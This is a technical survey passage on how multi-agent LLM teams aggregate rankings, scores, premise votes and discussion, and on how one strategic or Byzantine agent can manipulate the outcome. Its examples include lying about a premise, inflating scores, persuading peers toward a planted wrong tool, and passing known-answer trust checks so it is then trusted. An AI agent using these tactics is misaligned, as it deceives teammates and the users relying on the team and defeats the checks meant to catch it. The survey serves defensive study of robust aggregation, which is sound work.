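A ranking's fragility depends mostly on how evenly the ballots split. If 70 per cent of voters rank C above D, an attacker must replace more than 20 per cent of the ballots to reverse that majority, because each replaced ballot can take one vote from C and give it to D. If only 51 per cent rank C above D, replacing slightly over 1 per cent is enough. Goibert and colleagues computed the Kemeny ranking's breakdown function for three cases. When ballots were spread almost evenly over all possible rankings, a small attack completely reversed the result. When almost all ballots gave the same ranking, only a large attack succeeded. In the third case, almost all ballots were split between two rankings that differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. A very small attack could then swap that pair, but larger changes to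 the result required a large attack.

If a team needs only the top answer, a near-tie between C and D does no harm as long as both are far behind A. A near-tie for first place is dangerous, and in a team of seven the closest possible majority is four to three. Changing the ranking rule cannot help much in that case, because any strict ranking has to put one of the two answers first.

Goibert and colleagues propose allowing ties as a remedy. Their method, Downward Merge, starts from a ranking such as Kemeny's and puts options into a shared place, or bucket, if the ballots divide almost evenly between them. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D, and 52 per cent of voters prefer B to C, 51 per cent prefer C to D, and 70 per cent prefer B to D. A threshold that accepts splits of up to 52 per cent allows a tie between B and C or between C and D, but not among all three, because the preference for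 B over D is too strong. If several merges are possible, the method begins with the least even split that the threshold allows.

In tests with four options, Downward Merge made the result much harder to change when the ballots contained near-ties, and the merged result fitted the ballots almost as well as the Kemeny ranking. Merging made no difference when the ballots were almost uniform or almost unanimous. At the maximum threshold, all options share one bucket, so no attack can succeed, but the result contains no information.

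Part of that gain comes from how the paper measures change. In the main version, an attack that only turns a tie into a strict order counts as no change, but such an attack matters to a team that must return one answer. A tie between A and B is useful if the team then asks a person or gathers more evidence. If a fixed priority or another judge breaks the tie, the strategic member can target that step, and it can also create the tie deliberately by bringing a narrow lead under the threshold.

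### Dropping rankings that lie far from the rest

Another approach is to remove suspicious ballots before combining the rest. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) does this using the depth of a ranking, which is the largest possible distance between two rankings minus the ranking's average distance from the ballots. Rankings close to most ballots therefore have greater depth than unusual ones. Depth-trimmed Borda discards every ballot with depth at or below a threshold and applies the Borda count to the others.

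The method undoes the manipulation in which one of five voters overturned a Borda count by ranking the favourite last. Three ballots rank the options A, B, C, D, one ranks them B, A, C, D, and the manipulator's ranks them B, C, D, A. If the distance between two ballots is the number of pairs they rank in opposite order, the maximum for four options is six. The manipulator's ballot is at distance 3 from each of the first three ballots and 2 from the fourth. Its average distance over all five ballots, including itself, is 11/5, so its depth is 6 − 11/5 = 3.8. The honest ballots have depths of 5.2 and 5.0. A threshold of 4 therefore removes only the manipulator's ballot, and A then beats B by 11 points to 9.

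A more careful manipulator would submit B, C, A, D. That ballot has a depth of 4.6, so it passes the threshold and produces a 12–12 tie between A and B. Trimming limits how far a ballot can stray from the others, but it doesn't prevent manipulation. It also treats an honest agent with an unusual but correct ranking the same way as a liar.

The theorem in the 2022 paper compares the breakdown points of the two rules. If $\pi$ is the deepest ranking at distance $\delta$ from the deepest ranking overall, and $\mu$ is the threshold, then

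$$\frac{\varepsilon_\delta^{\text{Borda}}}{\varepsilon_\delta^{\text{trimmed}}} < \frac{D(\pi)}{\mu} < 1,$$

provided that the average depth of the ballots exceeds $\mu$. The ranking $\pi$ is the most plausible rival result. If its depth is three quarters of the threshold, the trimmed rule withstands more than 4/3 times as many adversarial ballots as plain Borda. The theorem concerns adversarial ballots added to an ever larger honest sample, so it does not say how many liars a team of seven can absorb.

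The paper's experiments also use large samples and a related procedure that removes the shallowest ballots until the majorities contain no cycles. In one experiment, Goibert and colleagues mixed 10,000 rankings of 12 items, scattered widely around one order, with 2,000 rankings concentrated around the opposite order. Trimming removed mainly the opposing rankings and brought the deepest ranking much closer to the true one. In another, they randomly altered a quarter of people's rankings of pictures by number of dots, and trimming still recovered the correct order. In neither experiment were the bad ballots deliberately kept close to the majority, as a strategic member would keep its own if it knew the threshold.

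### Robust scores in a network of paid evaluators

Tests with evaluators of language-model output show how the rules for combining scores behave outside worked examples. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, study a network that pays independent operators to run language models and uses evaluators' scores to help set the payment. They had five open models answer or summarise each of 400 questions and articles, and five small scoring models rate all 2,000 outputs from 0 to 10. As a stand-in for the truth, they measured how many words each output shared with a reference answer.

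Before any attack, one evaluator's scores already had a correlation of −0.487 with the stand-in for the truth, so it tended to rate worse outputs higher. The mean of the five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.581 with that stand-in, the trimmed mean 0.725 and the median 0.748. The best single evaluator reached 0.754, so the median did about as well without anyone having to know which evaluator was best. This is the study's clearest evidence for a robust rule, but it involves an inaccurate evaluator rather than a strategic one.

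Simulated attacks then ran for 5,000 rounds per setting. In each round, the system drew three of the five evaluators. The table shows how the average payment to the models changed when four of the five evaluators were malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large shifts | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
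| Every score lowered | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Every score raised | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

With four malicious evaluators in a pool of five, any three include at least two malicious ones, so the middle score is either malicious or between two malicious scores. When the malicious scores all shift in one direction, the median shifts with them, while the mean still gives the honest evaluator some weight. With three scores, the trimmed mean equals the median because dropping the highest and lowest leaves only the middle one.

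The breakdown point applies to the evaluators a system draws, not to its full pool. If two evaluators in a pool of five were bad, the pool would have an honest majority, but three in ten random draws of three would include both bad evaluators, who could then control the median. A system that samples evaluators to save money gives up some of the protection its full pool would provide.

The trust weights in the last column were meant to reduce the influence of unreliable evaluators over time, but they barely changed anything. After each round the system raises an evaluator's weight if its score lies within five points of the combined score and lowers it otherwise. That is a lax test on a ten-point scale, since even the most deviant evaluator differed by only about two points on average in the rounds without an attack. Tian and colleagues found that many weights rose to the maximum. The weights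 also depend on distance from a combined score that the malicious evaluators help to set. Tian and colleagues suggest inserting occasional questions with known answers, which would give the system a standard that the evaluators cannot influence.

The simulation measured payments for one output at a time, and its evaluators did not choose between answers, so it gives no flip rate. The evaluators also compared each output with a reference answer, which a team working on a new question would not have.

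### DecentLLMs and the spread of honest scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a leaderless system that more closely resembles an agent team. In many multi-agent systems, one agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A Byzantine leader can waste many rounds, and a mediocre proposal passes if enough voters have worse answers. In DecentLLMs, several worker agents answer at the same time, and a separate group of evaluators gives every answer 0 to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or departs from the instructions. The system combines the evaluators' score vectors for each answer with the geometric median and returns the answer with the highest result.

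The evaluators combine the scores themselves, so they all need the same set. Jo uses a broadcast protocol that prevents a Byzantine evaluator from sending different scores to different recipients. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, show that even agents who receive every message cannot in general find the geometric median of only the honest vectors, because they can't tell which vectors to leave out. Their algorithm brings the agents' results close together and keeps the error within a factor of $2\sqrt{d}$ of the best that any method could guarantee, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. That factor is about 4.5 for five criteria.

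On 100 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, DecentLLMs got 71 right, against 64 for a protocol with a two-thirds quota and 50 for one with a majority quota. Jo did not run the voting protocols but assumed that each would accept the lowest-ranked answer that could still collect enough votes. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under a two-thirds quota and the fifth-best under a majority. The figures therefore show how much accuracy is lost with an unlucky leader, not how often a real vote would go wrong. The seven-question gap between DecentLLMs and the two-thirds protocol could also be largely chance.

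Jo tested resilience with one question, ten workers and eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. One worker was Byzantine and had filled its answer with advertising and altered numbers. Jo then added Byzantine evaluators, which gave that answer 100 points and every other answer 0. The system returned a right answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but with seven it returned the Byzantine worker's answer.

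The published scores can be used to compare the geometric median with simpler rules. The eight honest evaluators gave the best right answer 710 points in total and the Byzantine answer 181. A mean of the evaluators' totals would still have chosen the right answer with five Byzantine evaluators (54.6 to 52.4), but the Byzantine answer with six (55.8 to 50.7). In this example, the geometric median therefore tolerated one more Byzantine evaluator than the mean. An ordinary median of the totals would have chosen the right answer even with seven, by 66 points to 39.

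The geometric median failed before its breakdown point, since seven Byzantine evaluators out of 15 are still a minority. The likely cause is that the honest evaluators disagreed about the separate criteria. Each vector pulls on the geometric median with the same force, whatever its distance. Seven identical Byzantine vectors have a combined force of seven, but eight honest vectors have a combined force of eight only if they all pull in the same direction. If half of them pull 29 degrees to one side and half 29 degrees to the other, their combined force drops just below seven and the geometric median lands exactly on the Byzantine vector.

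An earlier guarantee for the geometric median also has less margin when honest members disagree more. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, studied computers that train one model together, each sending a vector with a proposed update. With $n$ senders, $q$ of them bad, their guarantee covers any bad minority, but only if the typical distance of an honest vector from the true one, multiplied by $\frac{2(n-q)}{n-2q}\sqrt{n-q}$, is smaller than the length of the true vector. For seven senders, that multiplier is 5.9 with one bad sender and 16 with three. Taking the median of each entry separately needs a multiplier of only $\sqrt{n-q}$, or 2 with three bad senders. The proofs require these conditions, but a rule may do well outside them.

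Jo raises this objection too, and says that high variance among honest scores can leave the geometric median open to Byzantine influence. Jo says the effect did not appear in the experiment because the Byzantine answers were so visibly bad that honest evaluators gave them low scores. A strategic evaluator could back a more plausible wrong answer. Another worker in the same test gave one that received 643 points from the honest evaluators, against 710 for the best right answer. If one extra evaluator had given that wrong answer 100 points and all the others 0, the mean would have chosen it by 82.6 to 78.9, and the median by 85 to 84. A trimmed mean that drops one score at each end would still have chosen the right answer, by 87.1 to 84.9. One evaluator in nine could therefore have made two of the three rules choose the wrong answer, although the median's breakdown point is five in nine.

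Jo suggests several rounds of debate among the evaluators to bring their scores closer together. Debate would do this for the honest evaluators, but it would also let a Byzantine evaluator argue for its scores, which it cannot do while the evaluators work separately.

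## Votes on the steps of an argument

A team can vote yes or no on each step of an argument instead of scoring or ranking whole answers. In a single yes-or-no vote under majority rule, no member gains by voting against the option it prefers. But because the steps depend on one another, voting on them can bring back the incentive to lie.

Suppose three agents check the claim that change A caused the crash. They agree that the claim is true exactly when two premises hold: change A was running at the time (p), and it can produce the error in the log (q).

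| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majorities accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract existed, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that the problem can affect any group that decides connected questions, and call it the discursive dilemma.

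The dilemma needs at least three connected propositions. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that member's own judgments are consistent, so two majority decisions cannot contradict each other. Three majorities may have no member in common, as in the table. Grandi (2018) proves more generally, in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, that majority voting is always consistent exactly when the links between the propositions can be written as conditions on at most two propositions each. For example, "if step 1 holds, so does step 2" involves two propositions, while "if steps 1 and 2 hold, so does step 3" involves three. A team's majority votes therefore cannot contradict each other on a chain in which each step rests only on the one before, but they can on an argument that combines two earlier results.

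### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgments can meet four conditions when the questions include p, q and "p and q", so a better way of counting does not remove the problem. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) sets out the conditions. The rule must accept any complete and consistent set of judgments from each agent (universal domain). It must ignore which agent submitted which set (anonymity). If the same agents accept two propositions, the rule must treat both alike, whatever they are about and whatever else the agents believe (systematicity). The team's judgments must also be complete and consistent.

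The table is enough to prove this for three agents. Two agents accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity only the number of supporters matters, so the rule must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because that means denying p and denying q while affirming "p and q". A team of seven has the same problem if three agents accept both premises, one accepts only p, one only q, and two neither, because each proposition then has four supporters.

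A team therefore has to give something up. The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on p and on q and derives the conclusion, which violates systematicity. The conclusion-based procedure votes only on "p and q" and leaves the team without a view on the premises. A third procedure chooses the consistent set of judgments that differs least from the members' sets, much as the Kemeny method does for rankings. In the three-agent example, this produces a three-way tie between accepting everything, accepting only p and accepting only q, so a tie-break would decide the verdict.

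### One false vote on a premise

Suppose agent 3 wants the team to clear change A. Under the premise-based procedure, honest votes accept p and q by two to one each, and the team blames change A. If agent 3 lies and votes against q, q fails by two to one and the team clears change A. Under the conclusion-based procedure, honest votes already clear change A by two to one, and the team doesn't vote on q, so agent 3 gains nothing by lying about it.

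Agent 3 believes that change A is innocent, and it lies about a premise to get that verdict. Even a member with no private goal may therefore be tempted to lie. Agent 2 could likewise lie about p. If both lie, the team's record shows majorities against both premises, although a majority believed each of them.

Voting only on the conclusion prevents members from lying about their reasons, but they can still lie about the conclusion. A member that thinks change A is to blame but wants to protect it can vote "no", and will succeed whenever its vote decides the outcome. The user also can't check the group's reasons, because the vote doesn't record them.

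The two procedures also differ in accuracy. Suppose seven honest agents judge each of two premises correctly with probability 0.7, independently, and accept the conclusion only if they accept both premises. If both premises are true, premise voting reaches the right conclusion with probability 0.764 and conclusion voting with only 0.478, because each agent accepts both premises 49 per cent of the time. If one premise is false, premise voting is right with probability 0.890 and conclusion voting with 0.961. If all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, premise voting averages 0.88 and conclusion voting 0.85.

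Premise voting can also reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers who consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every premise passes by two to one. Similarly, if three agents each find a flaw in a different step of a solution, premise voting would accept it.

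### When lying cannot pay

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List identify the rules under which a member can never bring the team's judgment on any proposition into line with its own by misreporting. Under universal domain, these are exactly the rules that are independent, meaning the result on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and monotonic, meaning an extra vote for a proposition never causes the team to reject it. Premise voting isn't independent, because votes on p and q decide the conclusion.

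Their second theorem resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to rules that also return complete and consistent judgments and can both accept and reject each proposition open to doubt. For premises joined to a conclusion in this way, the only such rule that offers no opportunity to manipulate is a dictatorship, which always adopts one fixed member's judgments.

Whether a member uses an opportunity to manipulate the vote depends on its motives. Dietrich and List find that premise voting is safe if members care only about the team's reasons. If members care only about the outcome, premise and conclusion voting produce the same judgments in equilibrium, that is, when no member can do better by changing its vote alone. A strategic member nearly always cares only about the outcome, since it wants a particular answer whatever reasons the team records.

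One way round the theorem is to let the team leave some questions open. If every proposition needs at least $m$ of $n$ votes, the accepted propositions are always consistent exactly when

$$m > n - \frac{n}{z},$$

where $z$ is the size of the largest set of propositions that contradict one another only when taken all together. For $k$ premises and their conjunction, $z = k+1$. Seven agents therefore need a quota of five votes for two premises, six votes for three to five premises, and unanimity for six or more. Such a rule is independent and monotonic, so members who want the team to share their judgments have no reason to lie. But a strategic member that only wants to prevent a decision can simply vote against everything, and under unanimity it always succeeds.

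Another way to avoid the paradox is to restrict the opinions that members may hold. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the paradox disappears if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all its supporters stand on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments then match those of the middle member. The three agents in the table cannot be ordered this way. Discussion might bring a group's opinions into such an order, but a designer cannot count on that when one member has a reason to disrupt it.

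The same difficulty affects numerical estimates. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that when three or more quantities are linked, no rule can at once be safe from manipulation, treat members alike, be neutral between two rival sets of judgments and always return consistent results. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Expert 1 estimates €116,000, 25 million workers and €2,900 billion. For the first two quantities, expert 2 estimates €87,000 and 39 million, and expert 3 estimates €106,000 and 26 million. If the panel multiplies the median estimates of these two quantities, it gets €2,756 billion. Expert 1 can raise the total to its own figure by reporting 27.36 million workers instead of 25 million. The median protects each quantity from manipulation when members care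 about that quantity alone, but it does not protect a total calculated from several medians.

### How hard the lie is to find

Endriss and colleagues ask whether the difficulty of computing a useful lie could protect premise voting. They prove that deciding whether an agent can gain by lying is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof uses only three agents and builds an arbitrary logical formula into the conclusion. The third agent has the deciding vote on each of the formula's variables and can gain by lying only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard hard problem.

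The difficulty comes from the formula for the conclusion, so it offers no protection when the conclusion is simply "every step is correct". A member that wants a "no" only has to deny a step on which the others are evenly split. Even a complicated conclusion with ten premises allows only 1,024 possible ballots, and an agent can test them all. Endriss and colleagues warn against treating worst-case hardness as protection in practice. Their problem also assumes that the member knows everyone else's judgments, so keeping votes secret until the count is likely to protect a team more than the hardness result does.

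### Longer solutions give one member more chances

Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, remarks that natural examples of such problems outside the courts are not obvious. A team of agents that checks a solution step by step is one. Suppose the team accepts a solution only if a majority accepts every step. If the other members split evenly on any one step with probability $s$, and the steps are independent, a strategic member is pivotal on at least one of $k$ steps with probability

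$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

For seven agents that each judge a step correctly with probability 0.7, $s$ is 0.185. An agent's chance of being pivotal on at least one step is then 0.64 for five steps and 0.87 for ten. Such agents would be poor checkers, since an entirely honest team would accept a correct ten-step solution only about a quarter of the time. The table assumes that agents judge each step correctly with probability 0.9 and that every step of the solution is correct.

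| Steps | Other six split evenly at least once | Accepted, all honest | Accepted, one member always votes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.986 | 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.973 | 0.852 |
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.947 | 0.726 |
| 50 | 0.520 | 0.872 | 0.450 |

When the strategic member tries to block a correct solution that would otherwise pass, it succeeds in about 1 in 80 attempts if the argument has one step and about 2 in 5 if it has 50. It doesn't need to know where the others will split, because it can vote "no" on every step, but a member that does this is easy to spot.

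Getting a wrong solution accepted is harder. If exactly one step is wrong, the strategic member has to cast the deciding vote on that step. Voting "yes" on every step raises the solution's chance of passing from about 0.003 to 0.016, and adding correct steps barely changes these figures. If two steps are wrong, the group has to accept both.

Conclusion voting would not solve the problem for long solutions. An honest agent that rejects a solution whenever it rejects any step accepts a correct ten-step solution with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so a majority of seven such agents accepts it only 20 per cent of the time. Premise voting accepts it 85 per cent of the time, even with a strategic member.

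These calculations assume that the agents err independently of one another and from step to step. If the even splits cluster in a few difficult solutions, an agent's chance of being pivotal on at least one step grows more slowly as solutions get longer. The team can also send any step that passes or fails by one vote to a calculator or a person before deciding.

### Auditing the points where agents diverge

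Agents that solve a problem separately rarely write the same steps, so there is no common list to vote on. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* presents AgentAuditor, a system that combines the agents' solutions into a tree. It cuts each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meaning, so the tree branches wherever the solutions diverge. At each branching point, a separate model, the auditor, reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch. It checks the facts and logic, chooses a branch to follow, and repeats this until it reaches an answer.

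In tests with small open models on four benchmarks, mostly mathematics, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by 3.2 percentage points on average. Its advantage came from questions that the majority got wrong and a minority got right. It recovered the right answer to 65 per cent of these on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 82 per cent on AMC (competition problems). Where the majority was right, it lost about 3 per cent of the answers on GSM8K and 8 per cent on AMC. It therefore improves on majority voting if the majority is wrong on at least 4 per cent of the GSM8K questions that some agent gets right, or at least 9 per cent of such questions on AMC. Its gain on GSM8K was 3.3–4.1 points with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4–0.7 with a stronger, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

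In this system, the auditor considers a strategic member's branch even if no other member supports it. The member can therefore win without being pivotal, provided that its next few steps look better to the auditor than the honest ones. The system's designers also train the auditor to resist the majority when the evidence favours a smaller group, which helps an honest minority but may also help a persuasive liar. However, one written solution can diverge from another only once, so a single member can force at most one extra decision along the correct path, whereas under premise voting it can contest every step.

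The experiments measured recovery from honest mistakes, and the agents did not vote on premises. Neither the experiments nor the theorems show how often language-model agents run into the discursive dilemma, or whether an agent told to secure a "no" would think to deny a premise it believes. A direct test would have the same team judge the same problems under both procedures, with and without such an agent.

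## Models of discussion: how network shape and team size limit one stubborn member

When members discuss a question, a strategic member's power depends on who reads its messages and how much weight those readers give them. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) calculates this power with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, published in 1990 to describe how people influence one another's opinions.

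### The Friedkin–Johnsen update rule

Each agent's opinion is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. With only two answers, a single number is enough. Let 0 mean that the agent is certain of the right answer, A, and 1 that it is certain of the wrong one, B. After each round of messages, agent $i$ moves to

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Bigr].$$

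Here $s_i$ is the agent's starting opinion and $b_i(t)$ is its opinion after round $t$. The stubbornness $\gamma_i$ is the weight the agent keeps on its starting opinion in every round. The retention $\alpha_i$ divides the remaining weight between the agent's own latest opinion and its neighbours' opinions. The trust weight $w_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s weight on neighbour $j$, and each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

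Suppose an agent's opinion started at 0 and is now 0.2, while its neighbours' opinions average 0.6. With stubbornness 0.1 and retention 0.5, its next opinion is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.36. Retention slows the agent's move toward its neighbours, while stubbornness keeps pulling it back toward its starting opinion.

The discussion reaches a steady state when another round would not change any agent's opinion. If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, each final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights depend on the communication graph and on each agent's stubbornness, retention and trust.

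### One attacker that never moves

Suppose that $N$ agents all read each other (a complete graph), with retention 0 and equal trust in every neighbour. One attacker has stubbornness 1 and stays at 1. The honest agents all start at 0 and have the same stubbornness $\gamma$, so they all hold the same opinion $x$ in the steady state. Each of them reads the attacker and $N-2$ other honest agents, which gives

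$$x = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1+(N-2)x}{N-1}.$$

Multiplying by $N-1$ and collecting the terms in $x$ gives $x\,[(N-1)-(1-\gamma)(N-2)] = 1-\gamma$. The bracket simplifies to $1+\gamma(N-2)$, so

$$x = \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma(N-2)}.$$

The table gives the honest agents' opinion in the steady state and, for the two lower levels of stubbornness, after ten rounds.

| Team size | γ = 0, final | γ = 0, ten rounds | γ = 0.1, final | γ = 0.1, ten rounds | γ = 0.3, final |
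|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

If the honest agents have no stubbornness, the attacker wins at every team size, because nothing pulls them back. But the honest agents' distance from the attacker shrinks by a factor of $(N-2)/(N-1)$ in each round, so a team of 50 needs 34 rounds to get halfway. A limit on the number of rounds therefore protects a large team.

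If honest agents have some stubbornness, the formula gives $x > 1/2$ exactly when $N < 1/\gamma$. Honest agents with stubbornness 0.1 therefore end up favouring B in any team of fewer than ten. In a team of seven they finish at $x = 0.6$, so B would win 7–0 in a vote after a long discussion. If the same agents had voted without talking, A would have won 6–1.

Retention strengthens an agent's existing stubbornness. An agent with stubbornness $\gamma$ and retention $\alpha$ has the same steady state as one with no retention and stubbornness $\gamma/(1-(1-\gamma)\alpha)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, this effective stubbornness is 0.18, and the opinion of ten agents falls from 0.50 without retention to 0.33. If $\gamma$ is 0, retention only delays the attacker's victory, unless an agent retains its opinion completely.

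The effect of team size depends on the assumption of equal trust. If every honest agent instead gives the attacker a fixed trust weight $w$, the same algebra gives $x = (1-\gamma)w/(\gamma+(1-\gamma)w)$, which doesn't depend on team size. Adding agents helps only by reducing $w$. An attacker persuasive enough to get a trust weight of 0.2 moves honest agents with stubbornness $\gamma = 0.1$ to $x = 0.64$ in a team of any size.

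In a star, one agent at the centre, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, the leaves, which hear only from the hub. If the attacker is the hub of a ten-agent star, each leaf ends at (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and adding leaves changes nothing. If the attacker is a leaf, the hub's opinion $c$ and the honest leaves' opinion $l$ satisfy

$$c = 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{8}{9}\,l\right), \qquad l = 0.9\,c.$$

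Substituting gives $c = 0.1+0.72c$, so the hub ends at 0.36 and the other leaves at 0.32. Abedini and colleagues prove that this order (hub, complete graph, leaf) holds for every team of three or more if the honest agents' susceptibility and their trust in the attacker are the same in all three cases. Many agent systems route messages through a coordinator, which occupies the hub position.

### How well the model fits real discussions

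To test the model, Abedini and colleagues had teams of four, six or eight agents, connected in a star or a complete graph, discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Ministral 3, and 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, one on common sense and one on choosing the right software tool. The attacker's prompt gave it a randomly chosen wrong answer to defend as its own view. Each round, every agent reported a probability for each option. The agents never saw the update rule, and the researchers fitted its parameters to the reported probabilities afterwards.

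The fitted model accounted for between 85 per cent (Ministral 3) and 98 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) of the variation in opinions. Its typical error was between 0.04 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. When fitted only to opinions up to round 7, the model still accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in rounds 8 to 10.

These forecasts are a weaker test than they appear from the numbers, because opinions often settle early. In one published discussion, the right tool for sending a text message was "SMS_v2", and all five honest agents chose it at first. The attacker, a leaf, claimed that the obvious name was a trap and that the real tool was "petFood". The hub switched after one round, the other honest agents followed in the next, and no agent changed its choice again. A forecast that repeated the opinions from round 7 would have done well there, but the published fit statistics don't include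 this comparison.

In the same discussion, the hub read five leaves. If it had trusted them equally, it would have moved about a fifth of the way towards the attacker in one round. Instead it put a probability of 0.8 on "petFood", which the rule can reproduce only if the attacker had nearly four fifths of the hub's trust. The model can describe such persuasion afterwards by fitting the trust weights, but the graph alone would not have predicted it.

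On average, the attacker's position in the network had the predicted effect. The researchers measured attack success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. They counted only questions that all honest agents got right at the end of a discussion without an attacker. With six agents, attack success averaged 65 per cent for an attacker at the hub, 33 per cent in a complete graph and 24 per cent for an attacker at a leaf. Without an attacker, between 0 and 14 per cent of agents switched to a wrong answer, depending on the model and benchmark.

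The attacker's success varied at least as much between language models as between graphs. When agents in a complete graph were prompted to be highly agreeable and unassertive, the attacker converted 97 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash agents and 3 per cent of GPT-5 mini agents on the common-sense questions.

GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B also departed from the Friedkin–Johnsen model's prediction that more agreeable agents are easier to capture. In complete graphs, highly agreeable agents running on these language models gave way less often than moderately agreeable ones on both benchmarks. This may be because the prompt for high agreeableness told agents to shift further when several peers agreed. Four honest peers would then outweigh one attacker by more than they do under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, which is linear and gives no extra weight to a majority.

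### What stubbornness costs

More stubborn agents are harder for both an attacker and their teammates to sway. Abedini and colleagues argue that strong stubbornness keeps a team from agreeing and gives a mistaken but stubborn honest agent too much influence. They measure neither effect, but the model can be used to estimate the first.

Suppose ten honest agents form a complete graph with equal trust and retention 0, and six start at 0 and four at 1. Their average stays at 0.4 throughout. With stubbornness 0.1, the six end at 0.36 and the four at 0.45, so everyone favours A. With stubbornness 0.5, they end at 0.21 and 0.68, and the team is still split six to four. The minority switches to A only if stubbornness is below about 0.18. Protecting a unanimous team of ten from one attacker requires stubbornness above 0.1, so a designer who wants both has only the narrow range between 0.1 and about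 0.18. The lower limit falls as the team grows, because the attacker can win over a team of $N$ only if stubbornness $\gamma$ is below $1/N$.

In the experiments, telling the honest agents to be stubborn generally lowered attack success, and it worked best when they were also told to be persuasive. Ministral 3, the smallest model, stayed vulnerable under every prompt. Increasing the team from four agents to eight also generally helped, but not enough to offset the effect of having the attacker at the hub.

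### Adjusting trust

Judging by the formulas, a third remedy is to lower the trust weight on the attacker and leave the other weights unchanged. In the trust-adaptive defence of Abedini and colleagues, the system's owner gives the agents some questions with known answers and scores the answer each agent gives before any discussion. Every message then carries its sender's trust score, and the prompt tells agents to follow the most trusted peers instead of the majority.

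In the warm-up version, each agent answers ten test questions, and its trust score is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent accuracy gives 0.64. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The score of an attacker that always answers wrongly falls to about 0.12 after five updates, which take 25 questions on average. A combined version starts with the warm-up scores and then updates them. The table shows attack success, averaged over graphs and benchmarks, for an ordinary attacker and for an adaptive one that answers the warm-up questions correctly.

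| Attacker | Defence | Ministral 3 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | Sparse | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary | Warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive | Warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive | Combined | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

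Against the ordinary attacker, the warm-up scores worked for all five models, but the sparse updates made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly worse. Against the adaptive attacker, fixed scores did far more harm than no defence, because the prompt instructed honest agents to follow a liar with a perfect record. The combined version undid much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence against the ordinary attacker.

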